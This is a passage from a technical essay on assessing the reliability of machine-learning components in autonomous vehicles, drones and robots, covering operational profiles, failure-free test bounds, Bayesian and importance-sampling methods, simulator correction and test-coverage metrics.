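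The method needs no labels, so any camera on a working vehicle can supply the data, but the result is only as representative as the images. Zhao and colleagues note that people usually balance training sets so that a classifier learns rare categories as well as common ones, and a density fitted to such a set describes the collectors' choices. Their own demonstration has this limitation because it uses CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of photographs in each of its ten classes. The compression might also discard the detail that makes an image hard to classify. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* extends the approach to underwater and ground vehicles.

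### One profile or several

A drone maker with many customers has to decide whose profile to use. Suppose its drones fly at three kinds of site and fail with the same invented probabilities as before: 0.0001 on a clear day, 0.0005 at night, 0.001 in rain and 0.02 in icing. The maker wants to claim at most one failure in 1,000 flights.

| Site | Share of all flights | Clear day | Night | Rain | Icing | Failure probability |
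|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.00014 |
| Coast | 40% | 60% | 20% | 19% | 1% | 0.00055 |
| Mountains | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.00226 |
| All sites | 100% | 75% | 15% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0.00052 |

With a single average profile, the claim is true, with one failure in about 1,900 flights. This is the right figure for anyone who cares about the total, such as an insurer that covers every drone or a regulator who wants to minimise deaths across a country. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend the average as a best guess for a new site about which nobody knows anything. But there may be no customer whose flights match the average. Mountain customers' drones fail once in about 440 flights, and account for 44% of the failures but only a tenth of the flights.

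With a separate profile for each site, the mountain customers would know this before they buy. Separate profiles are necessary when each site needs its own approval, as a dangerous plant does, because the average over other plants is then irrelevant. The same reasoning applies to seasons, since a rate averaged over the year understates the risk in January. The maker bears more of the cost, because it has to build and test several profiles. Customers still bear the risk that their site doesn't match the profile named after it.

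A stricter option is to require the drone to meet the target in every subgroup, which here means every class of flight. The drone meets it on clear days, at night and in rain, but misses it by a factor of twenty in icing. The case for this rule is strongest when the subgroups are groups of people. A car that is very safe around adults can have a good average while being dangerous around children, and the children gain nothing from the adults' safety. The rule also protects against errors in the profile, because if every class meets the target, every mix of those classes does too.

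Most of the burden then falls on the developer, who has to collect enough evidence for each class, however rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe a class that makes up 1% of demands and fails 10% of the time. If 1,000 tests are run in proportion to the profile, only ten come from this class, and there is a 35% chance that none of them fails. The tester can instead run 100 tests from the class and correct for the extra tests when calculating the overall failure rate. If the developer responds by removing icing from the ODD, mountain customers lose the service when they may need it most. Someone also still has to choose the subgroups, and the choice matters because a system could meet the target for children overall but miss it for children in wheelchairs.

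The remaining option is to take the worst case over a set of plausible profiles. If $\mathcal{P}$ is that set and $\theta_k$ is the failure probability for class $k$, the assessor reports

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_k p_k\,\theta_k$$

Suppose icing could affect 5% to 15% of flights at a mountain site, with the share of clear-day flights falling as icing increases. The worst case is 15%, at which the drone fails once in about 300 flights. If the assessor admits every possible mix of conditions, the worst mix consists entirely of icing flights, and the result is the same as requiring every class to meet the target. A smaller set of mixes, such as the 5% to 15% range, gives a less severe result.

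This option suits a maker who can't tell who will buy the drone or how they will use it. Its weakness is that the choice of $\mathcal{P}$ can determine the result. If the set is too wide, the maker pays for reliability that no customer needs, or abandons a useful product. If it is too narrow, customers whose use falls outside it bear the risk, and the term "worst case" may make them overconfident.

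### Mission profiles in defence

Military buyers usually write a profile into the requirements. The US Army's version, the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile, sets out the missions a system will perform in peace and war, how often it will perform each one, and how much time it will spend in different terrain and climates. For a supply robot, it might specify that 70% of missions are road deliveries and 30% are cross-country. Testers can then run trial missions in the same proportions and calculate a failure rate that reflects the buyer's planned use.

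A written profile also settles who is responsible for what. Littlewood and Strigini advise customers to approve it in the project documents, to prevent a dispute if the software proves unreliable only because people use it in ways the contract didn't describe. A supplier that meets the agreed profile has done its job, and soldiers who use the robot outside that profile bear the risk.

Recent US guidance for autonomous systems emphasises variety more than fixed proportions. According to slides from the defence information centre CSIAC (2025), manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which establishes whether a system works in realistic use. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, for which the department considers the test procedures immature. The department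 has two guidebooks for the earlier, developmental stage, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

In operational testing, the Department of Defense requires a separate set of test data that developers never see. Testers base it on existing scenarios, such as those that defence planners use, and it must represent real operations. It must also include examples unlike the training data, to show whether the system can cope with change. Because these unusual cases distort the raw error rate, testers have to keep them separate from the representative cases or reweight the two groups. The department's manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, but does not specify a metric.

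The guidebook on autonomous systems puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and threats in the billions or trillions. The Department of Defense warns that testers who use only ideal conditions will overestimate the system, and that developers who start without a concept of how the military will use it may build it for the wrong conditions. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, add that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. Their framework, which several of them wrote at the department's AI office, limits the main assurance claim to operation within a "defined scope".

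### Opponents who adapt

An enemy who learns that a drone handles something badly will make sure that the drone meets it, whereas ice forms regardless of the drone's weaknesses. When a drone faces such an enemy, the share of each class of demand depends on the drone's failure probabilities, so no fixed distribution remains valid for long.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone misidentifies 0.1% of ordinary vehicles and 30% of a certain kind of decoy. In past operations, 1% of the objects it met were such decoys, so its error rate was about 0.4%. If the enemy discovers the weakness and deploys enough of these decoys to make up half of all objects, the error rate rises to about 15%, even though the drone has not changed and the old profile may have been accurate when the assessors wrote it. Retraining the drone on decoys would help, but the enemy can then look for its next weakness. Collecting more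 logs won't solve this, because they record how opponents behaved towards earlier systems.

Testers therefore attack the system themselves. When they test how well a system survives attack, the Department of Defense requires them to include techniques aimed at the AI itself, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training or test data, and evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to deceive the finished system. Kapusta and colleagues call for rigorous red-teaming, in which specialists attack the system as an enemy would. They warn that separate security and safety reviews can miss such attacks. Security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks the reliability of a robot's machinery, and both may overlook a patch stuck to a wall that makes the robot swerve.

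A red team looks for the worst input it can find, so its success rate is not a probability of failure in operation and should not be included in a weighted sum. An assurance case can instead give a failure rate for natural conditions under a stated target distribution and, as a separate claim, describe which attacks the system withstood and how much skill, time and inside knowledge the attackers had. Even if they found nothing, a better-informed team might succeed a month later. The Department of Defense therefore requires test strategies to identify which measures testers will have to re-evaluate as the threat changes.

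## From test results to a confidence bound

Once the utility and the drone maker have agreed on a target distribution, they can draw test flights from it at random and count the failures. From that count, the assessor can claim a confidence bound, which is an upper limit on the failure probability at a stated level of confidence. The count doesn't give the exact probability, because an unreliable drone may, by chance, fail rarely in the tests.

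### The failure-free rule

Let $q$ be the largest failure probability per demand that the utility will accept. A drone with exactly that probability passes one random test with probability $1-q$, and $N$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-q)^N$. The assessor picks a small number $\alpha$ and solves

$$(1-q)^N = \alpha, \qquad N = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{q}$$

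A drone whose failure probability is exactly at the limit $q$ passes all $N$ tests with probability $\alpha$, and a worse drone is less likely to pass them all. If the real drone passes them all, the assessor claims with confidence $1-\alpha$ that its failure probability is below $q$. The assessor needs about $3/q$ tests without a failure for 95% confidence and about $4.6/q$ for 99%.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard example. After 4,602 demands without failure, an assessor can claim a failure probability below 0.001 with 99% confidence. The formula gives 4,602.9, which rounds up to 4,603. If the assessor instead starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the result is 4,602.

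The rule can reject good systems. The inspection drone with a true failure probability of 0.00046 has less than half the failure probability this target allows, yet it has only a 12% chance of completing 4,603 flights without a failure. An assessor who plans from the start to allow one failure needs about 6,600 flights to support the same claim. If the assessor instead extends the campaign only after a failure, the drone has two chances to pass, and a drone exactly at the limit would pass about 1.6% of the time instead of 1%.

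Nuclear engineers have used such tests on the software-based primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor. The designers wanted the system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but Bishop and colleagues recount that experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on other evidence, such as analysis of the code. Extensive random testing later supported it with high confidence.

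Testing for the original figure would have taken about 46,000 demands without a failure. Some flight-critical electronics have a target of one failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating that at 99% confidence would take more than 500,000 years of failure-free running on a single unit.

### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation is valid only under four assumptions:

- The test distribution matches the target distribution, so that testers pick each kind of demand as often as it will occur in use.
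- The tests are independent. A thousand landings on one pad in one calm afternoon are not a thousand independent tests.
- The testers detect every failure and raise no false alarms. If they miss half the failures, 4,603 apparently clean tests support a bound of only about 0.002.
- The system stays the same throughout the tests and afterwards.

Developers of self-driving cars routinely break the last assumption by updating the software between tests. Strictly, each update resets the count of test miles to zero. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, consider an argument for still counting the miles driven before an update. If a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents, the car's accident rate may stay roughly constant while the machine-learned part changes. But they concede that an update can change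 which errors the safety system has to catch.

They also tried to model the improvement directly by fitting eight reliability growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars. These models extrapolate the trend in the gaps between failures. Here the failures were 528 disengagements, when a human driver took over. Most of the models systematically overestimated or underestimated reliability until the researchers corrected them using the models' past errors. The best corrected estimate gave the cars an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues consider such models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. If the latest update made the car much worse, the model would go on predicting improvement until the next failure.

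### Miles and road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the failure-free rule to road deaths and counts each mile as a demand. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To claim with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a developer needs

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

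without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years, and nobody could change their software in the meantime.

Even at 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, the developer still needs about 64 million miles. Choosing a more common event reduces the mileage far more than lowering the confidence level does. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so at 95% confidence the same rule requires about 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, but it had been in 11 crashes, so the failure-free version of the rule no longer applied to it.

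Real fleets will eventually kill someone, and a developer may then want to estimate the fatality rate instead of bounding it. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, the developer must observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human fatality rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A fleet twice as safe would need twice as many miles, because deaths would be rarer.

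A developer whose cars are truly 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive them 4.97 billion miles to show that they are any safer, according to the RAND figure that Zhao and colleagues quote. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety, as measured by deaths, through test-driving alone.

They compare cars that can drive anywhere with the average for all US roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times higher. A robotaxi restricted to one city needs a human benchmark for the roads inside its ODD. If people die less often on those roads, the required mileage goes up.

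### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The RAND calculation uses only the road tests, but engineers have usually simulated the car, reviewed its design and verified parts of it before it reaches a public road. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this earlier evidence as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, whereas in the failure-free rule it means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

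Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. With little or no failure data, the details they invent to complete the prior can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Bishop and colleagues developed the idea in response to an informal argument from safety assessments: "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.00001, so I can safely treat it as 0.001." The assessor has not accounted for the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that is the probability that the system fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1%, ten times the assessor's 0.001. Passing even a short test greatly reduces this chance, because it rules out a system that always fails. After 100 demands without a failure, the worst remaining possibility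 is a system that fails about once in 100 demands, and the overall chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 0.00005.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to cars. The assessor states a prior confidence $\theta$ that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal $\epsilon$. After $N$ miles without a death, the assessor wants confidence $c$ in a less demanding bound $p$. The least favourable prior places the good cars exactly at $\epsilon$ and the bad ones just above $p$, where they are hardest to distinguish from acceptable ones. Bayes' theorem then gives

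$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^N$$

The left side is the odds that the car meets the bound. On the right side, each clean mile multiplies the prior odds by a number slightly above 1.

Suppose the goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers and the bound is the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence in the bound, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence is about 50%.

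The advantage disappears if anyone dies during the tests. The table compares this method with the simple Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing. In the first row, that calculation gives almost the same answer as RAND's.

| Claimed bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths in testing | Miles needed, all rates equally likely | Miles needed, conservative, 90% prior confidence |
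|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 0.412 | 1 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 0.872 | 43 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

Zhao and colleagues also list RAND-style figures for the last two rows, but those are the miles needed to support the weaker claim that such a car beats the human rate.

One death raises the required mileage so much because the least favourable prior changes. Under the new prior, a good car would have one death in $10^{15}$ miles, the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. A death is then strong evidence that the car isn't one of the good ones. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on that lowest rate. If the assessor could rule out anything better than one death in $10^{12}$ miles, the middle row would fall from 3.88 billion to about 2.2 billion miles.

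The method also never supports a bound below the engineering goal, however many clean miles the cars drive, because the assessor has expressed no belief about anything better. Someone has to justify the 90% prior confidence, too. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple safety system that does not use machine learning, but they describe supporting strong enough prior beliefs for cars as an unsolved problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, an engineer who had revisited RAND's problem defends the approach as more realistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. That is a good reason for some prior confidence, but it doesn't show that 90% is the right number for a goal of one death in about 9 billion miles.

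The method is more convincing for modest targets. One example is a robot that inspects offshore rigs, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a bound of one in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the robot meets the goal needs about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the failure-free rule. An operator can drive either distance, and engineers can plausibly gather evidence about the goal in advance.

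### Doubting that the tests are independent

The same approach can deal with doubt about the assumptions themselves. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let each test result depend on the one before. In their model, $x$ is the failure probability and $\lambda$ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of passing all $N$ tests is

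$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{N-1}$$

If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to $(1-x)^N$. If $\lambda = 1$, every test repeats the first result and the expression reduces to $1-x$. A system that fails with probability 0.0002 then has a 99.98% chance of passing every test, regardless of the number of tests.

In their example, the assessor wants a failure probability below 0.0001 and allows a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. The assessor also allows a 5% chance of negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, but this has no visible effect. The following table gives approximate figures for one of their three priors, in which the assessor is 63% confident in the bound before testing.

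| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Conservative confidence with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Beyond a certain point, more passed tests make the assessor less confident. If the tests are independent, only an extremely reliable system is likely to pass a million of them, and such systems have little prior probability. A mediocre system could easily pass them all if they were effectively the same test, and a longer clean record makes this explanation more likely. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and a detector that misses failures as possible reasons the tests would all give the same result.

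The fall to zero depends on the choice of prior as well as on the doubt. All three priors rule out a failure probability of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the two kinds of confidence agree much better when the assessor gives some probability to the software being perfect. Perfection may be reasonable to believe in for a small protection program, but it is much less plausible for a neural network that reads camera images. In either case, testers who see a very long record without failures should check their detector, for instance by planting known faults, before they run more tests.

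### Flying more often in ice

If testers add icing flights because random flights rarely meet ice, they have to correct for the added flights when they estimate the overall failure probability.

In stratified sampling, they fix the number of tests $n_k$ in each class and count the failures $f_k$. The estimate of the overall failure probability, with its variance, is

$$\hat P = \sum_k p_k \frac{f_k}{n_k}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \sum_k p_k^2\,\frac{\theta_k(1-\theta_k)}{n_k}$$

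where $p_k$ is the target share of class $k$ and $\theta_k$ its true failure probability. Importance sampling extends this to conditions that don't fall into classes. Testers draw each demand $x$ from a test distribution $g$ that favours difficult conditions and weight the result by $p(x)/g(x)$, where $p$ is the target distribution. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The average weighted result is

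$$\sum_x g(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,I(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = P(\text{failure})$$

The test distribution cancels out, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many campaigns. This requires correct weights and a test distribution that includes every condition in which the system could fail in use.

In an invented campaign, the testers fly the drone 10,000 times and give icing 15% of the flights instead of 1%.

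| Flights | Target share | Test flights | Weight per flight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 4,000 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 20% | 2,500 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rain | 9% | 2,000 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Icing | 1% | 1,500 | 0.067 | 30 | 2.0 |
| All flights | 100% | 10,000 | | 33 | 3.7 |

The raw failure rate is 0.33%, but the estimate for the target mix is $3.7/10{,}000 = 0.00037$, fairly close to the true value of 0.00046. One failure on a clear day would have added 1.75 to the weighted total, as much as 26 failures in ice. If the share of icing flights turns out to be 2%, the contribution of icing failures doubles, and the testers can recalculate the estimate without flying again because they kept the counts for each class.

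The campaign is much less useful for obtaining a confidence bound. A simple way to get 95% confidence overall is to bound the failure probability in each of the four classes at 98.75% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%, and then take the weighted sum. This gives a bound of about 0.0019, which is five times the estimate and too high to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 flights. About 40% of the bound comes from clear days, even though the drone never failed on them, because 4,000 flights without a failure can't rule out a failure probability of 0.001 at 98.75% confidence. If the testers had flown 10,000 times in the target mix and seen four failures, the ordinary 95% bound would have been about 0.0009.

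Testers who oversample icing therefore learn more about icing and less about the common classes. Even the best possible allocation, which puts about 9% of flights in icing, only reduces the variance of the estimate to about half of what random flights from the target mix would give. The gain is large when failures are concentrated in a tiny part of the distribution and the testers have good reason to believe that the rest is safe.

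Guerriero and colleagues adapted the idea to image classifiers. Their method, cited in a 2021 paper on deep learning by Zhao and colleagues, looks for inputs likely to expose misclassifications and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Testers can have a large pool of unlabelled images and pay mainly for labelling, so they save money by labelling the informative ones.

Driving simulators allow much larger reductions in testing, because on most simulated miles nothing happens that could cause a crash. In 2023, Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car to behave dangerously at critical moments, which made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They then weighted the results to recover the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

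The weights multiply along a drive. If another driver brakes sharply in one situation out of 1,000 and the simulator makes this happen half the time, each such event has a weight of 0.002, and two of them in one drive have a combined weight of 0.000004. Over hundreds of decisions, a few drives can have very large weights and dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the uneventful moments from the training data. Their method estimates the crash rate in the simulated traffic faster, but it doesn't by itself show that real drivers brake as often as the simulated ones.

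### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Simulated flights are cheap but may be wrong about which flights fail. Engineers can correct for this by flying a small number of real missions and repeating each one in the simulator under the same conditions. Let $S$ be 1 if a simulated flight fails and $R$ be 1 if a real one does. With $M$ simulated flights and $n$ pairs, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - S_i)$$

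The first term is the simulator's failure rate and the second is its average error. If the engineers draw both sets of missions from the target distribution, the estimate is unbiased even when the simulator is inaccurate. Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and prediction-powered inference is a recent family of methods built on the same idea.

Suppose the drone misses its landing pad on 6% of 100,000 simulated landings. In 500 real landings, it misses 36 times, and the simulator predicts a miss on 26 of those 500. The simulator underestimates the miss rate by 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. The precision depends on how often the simulator and the real drone disagree. If only the real drone misses on 14 landings and only the simulated drone misses on 4, the standard error is about 0.85 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for the real landings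 alone. Without the simulator, reaching the same precision would take about 430 more real landings.

But a simulator saves far fewer real flights when failures are rare. Suppose the simulator and the real drone agree on all 500 flights. By the failure-free rule, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that the two disagree on fewer than 0.6% of flights. If the target is one failure in 1,000 flights, that bound is six times too high. To show that the simulator misses no more than one failure in 1,000 flights, they need about 3,000 real flights, as many as without a simulator. They can avoid this only with other evidence about the simulator, such as measurements showing that it reproduces the physics of ice on a rotor.

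### Assessing a classifier cell by cell

For camera images, the classes in the weighted sum can be small cells of similar inputs, with each cell's share, $p_i$, taken from a kernel density estimate. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues obtain each cell's failure probability, $\theta_i$, by testing the classifier's robustness there, meaning whether it still gives the right answer after small changes to the input.

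They first choose the cell size. In the image datasets they rely on, any two images with different correct labels are at least $2r$ apart, so a small enough cell should contain only one correct label. Their main example is the toy problem with points in a unit square. They estimate $r$ at 0.004013 and choose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives $250 \times 250 = 62{,}500$ cells.

Next, they need the correct label for each cell. If all the labelled data in a cell have the same label, they use that label. If the labels conflict, they assume the classifier always fails there. Many cells are empty, and for these they draw random points in the cell and accept the classifier's majority answer as correct. They then estimate $\theta_i$ as the fraction of random points in the cell that the classifier gets wrong.

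Finally, they combine the cells:

$$\hat P = \sum_i \hat p_i\hat\theta_i, \qquad V = \sum_i \left[\hat\theta_i^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i) + \hat p_i^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_i) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i)\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_i)\right]$$

The 97.5% confidence bound is $\hat P + 1.96\sqrt{V}$. The variance formula treats the errors in all the shares and failure probabilities as independent. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify. It can't be exactly true of the shares, because they come from the same recorded data and must add up to 1.

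| Two-dimensional data | Error on test set | Estimated failure probability | Reported 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The published bounds look too tight. The paper gives a variance of 0.000004 for the main example. The standard deviation is therefore 0.002, and the formula gives a bound of about 0.9% rather than the published 0.49%. The published bounds follow only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations, or if the square root was left out of the calculation.

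The estimates are also surprisingly low. If the test set represents actual use, its error rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, yet the cell method gives a figure almost four times lower in the main example and almost ten times lower with sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the robustness of these classifiers. Another likely reason is that if a classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts it as right throughout. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is largest with sparse data and smallest with dense data. An assessor could check this by having people label a sample of the empty cells.

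The other difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two produces $2^{3072}$ cells. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore test a random sample of cells around recorded images and compute an average weighted by the estimated densities. Testing one cell took 0.43 seconds for handwritten digits and 6.74 seconds for colour photographs, so 10,000 photograph cells would take about 19 hours. The confidence bound for this version includes only the error from sampling cells, not the errors in the density and robustness estimates, which may well be larger.

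The method was tested on two robots, one of them a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Each image was compressed from 196,608 numbers to 8 before the density was estimated. Training the vehicle's classifier on deliberately altered images lowered its estimated failure probability.

The other was a real ground vehicle that read five kinds of traffic sign. The same kind of training reduced its classifier's average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a classifier less reliable overall. These trials show that engineers can run the method on realistic images, but not that its estimates are accurate. Checking that would require comparing the estimates with failures counted over many missions.

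### Robots trained on a sample of environments

All these methods assess a finished system on tests separate from its training. A robotics team may have a limited number of environments, such as rooms with different arrangements of furniture, and want to use all of them for training. The robot's failure rate in those rooms is then too optimistic an estimate of its failure rate in new ones, because the team chose the controller to do well in the training rooms.

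Majumdar, Farid and Sonar dealt with this problem by applying PAC-Bayes bounds, a tool from the theory of machine learning, to robot control. Before looking at the environments, the team chooses a probability distribution $P_0$ over possible controllers. Training turns it into another distribution, $P$, and the robot draws its controller from $P$ at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of the $N$ training environments,

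$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $C(P)$ is the expected failure rate in a new environment and $\hat C(P)$ is the average failure rate in the training environments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$, measures how far training has moved the distribution from $P_0$. Tailoring the controllers closely to the training environments makes this term large, which weakens the guarantee.

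Suppose the divergence is 10, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the controllers fail in 5% of the training environments. With 1,000 environments, the bound on the failure rate in a new one is about 15%, and with 10,000 it is about 8%. This form of the bound is impractical for very low failure rates, because its square-root term stays above 0.001 until the team has about 12 million environments. If the controllers never fail in training, a sharper form with the same divergence gives a bound of 0.001 after about 20,000 environments. The failure-free rule would give that bound after 4,603 environments not used in training, so a team that can get that many is better off reserving them for testing.

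The proof of the guarantee also requires the team to draw its environments independently from the same distribution as the environments the robot will meet later. If a team trains a drone in thousands of computer-generated forests, the bound holds for new forests from the same generator, but it holds for real forests only to the extent that the generator produces each kind of forest as often as the drone will encounter it.

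## Estimating what the tests have not reached

Suppose the inspection drone makes 10,000 test flights, drawn at random from the target mix, and fails on four of them. A condition that occurs on one flight in 20,000, such as insects covering the camera lens, has a 61% chance of appearing on none of those flights. If it doesn't appear, the engineers would see the same four failures even if the drone would fail every time it met that condition.

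The confidence bound on the average failure probability still holds for the whole mix of conditions. Rare conditions had a fair chance of appearing in the random sample, so the bound allows for the ones that didn't appear. But it gives almost no information about any single missing condition. By the failure-free rule, a condition absent from all 10,000 flights could still occur on up to 0.03% of flights, at 95% confidence, and the drone's failure probability on those flights could be anything from 0 to 1. If the engineers picked the test flights by hand, they also don't know what share of flights the missing conditions make up in total.

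*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) expresses a classifier's overall accuracy as a weighted sum of its accuracy in two classes of conditions, those with enough data and those with too little. If a classifier is right 99% of the time in well-tested conditions, and 5% of its inputs in use come from other conditions, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 94.05% to 99.05%. Conditions with too little data can lie well inside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images.

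### Values, pairs and triples

Coverage is the share of listed conditions that the tests have included. The simplest list contains the values of one attribute. *WM-Cov* (2026), a paper on simulated driving tests, divides the number of values that occur in at least one test by the number permitted. It also counts selected pairs of values, because failures often arise from a particular combination of context and behaviour.

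With ten attributes of five values each, the lists quickly become long. Five flights can cover every value if each flight uses a different value of every attribute.

| List | Entries | Fewest tests needed | Covered by those five flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 50 | 5 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | at least 25 | 20% |
| Triples of values | 15,000 | at least 125 | 4% |
| Full combinations | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 0.00005% |

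If the tests cover 100% of values, the drone has flown at least once in icing and at least once in a 12-metre-per-second wind, but perhaps never in both together. If they cover 100% of pairs, it has flown in both together, but perhaps never in both at night. Even if they cover 100% of triples, some combinations of four may be untested. None of these scores shows that the drone passed, and one pass would be weak evidence, since a drone that fails half the time in some combination has an even chance of passing one test there. The scores also do not reflect how often each value or combination occurs in use, and they leave out any attribute missing from the ODD.

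Merging value coverage and pair coverage into one score can hide a gap. *WM-Cov* takes their weighted average. If values get a weight of 0.8, the five flights score 84%, although they miss four pairs in five. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites researchers who consider it an open problem what level of coverage from such combinations is meaningful.

### Scenarios from recorded traffic

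Developers can also extract scenarios from recordings of real traffic and store them in a database. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measure how well such a database covers the ODD and how much of the recorded driving it represents. They used HighD, a set of drone videos of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. Treating each vehicle in turn as the one under test, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another car cutting in.

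To measure coverage of the ODD, they gave the scenarios tags, such as "truck" or "at side left lane". Let $s_{ij}$ be the number of scenarios in category $j$ with tag $i$. With $I$ tags and $J$ categories, the score is

$$\text{Tag coverage} = \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\min\left(1, \frac{s_{ij}}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples wanted for each pairing of tag and category. The score reaches 100% when every tag occurs at least $n$ times in every category. HighD scored 100% for $n = 10$. But the 18 tags describe only the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of vehicles. None concerns weather, light or road layout, so the data could score 100% without a single rainy day.

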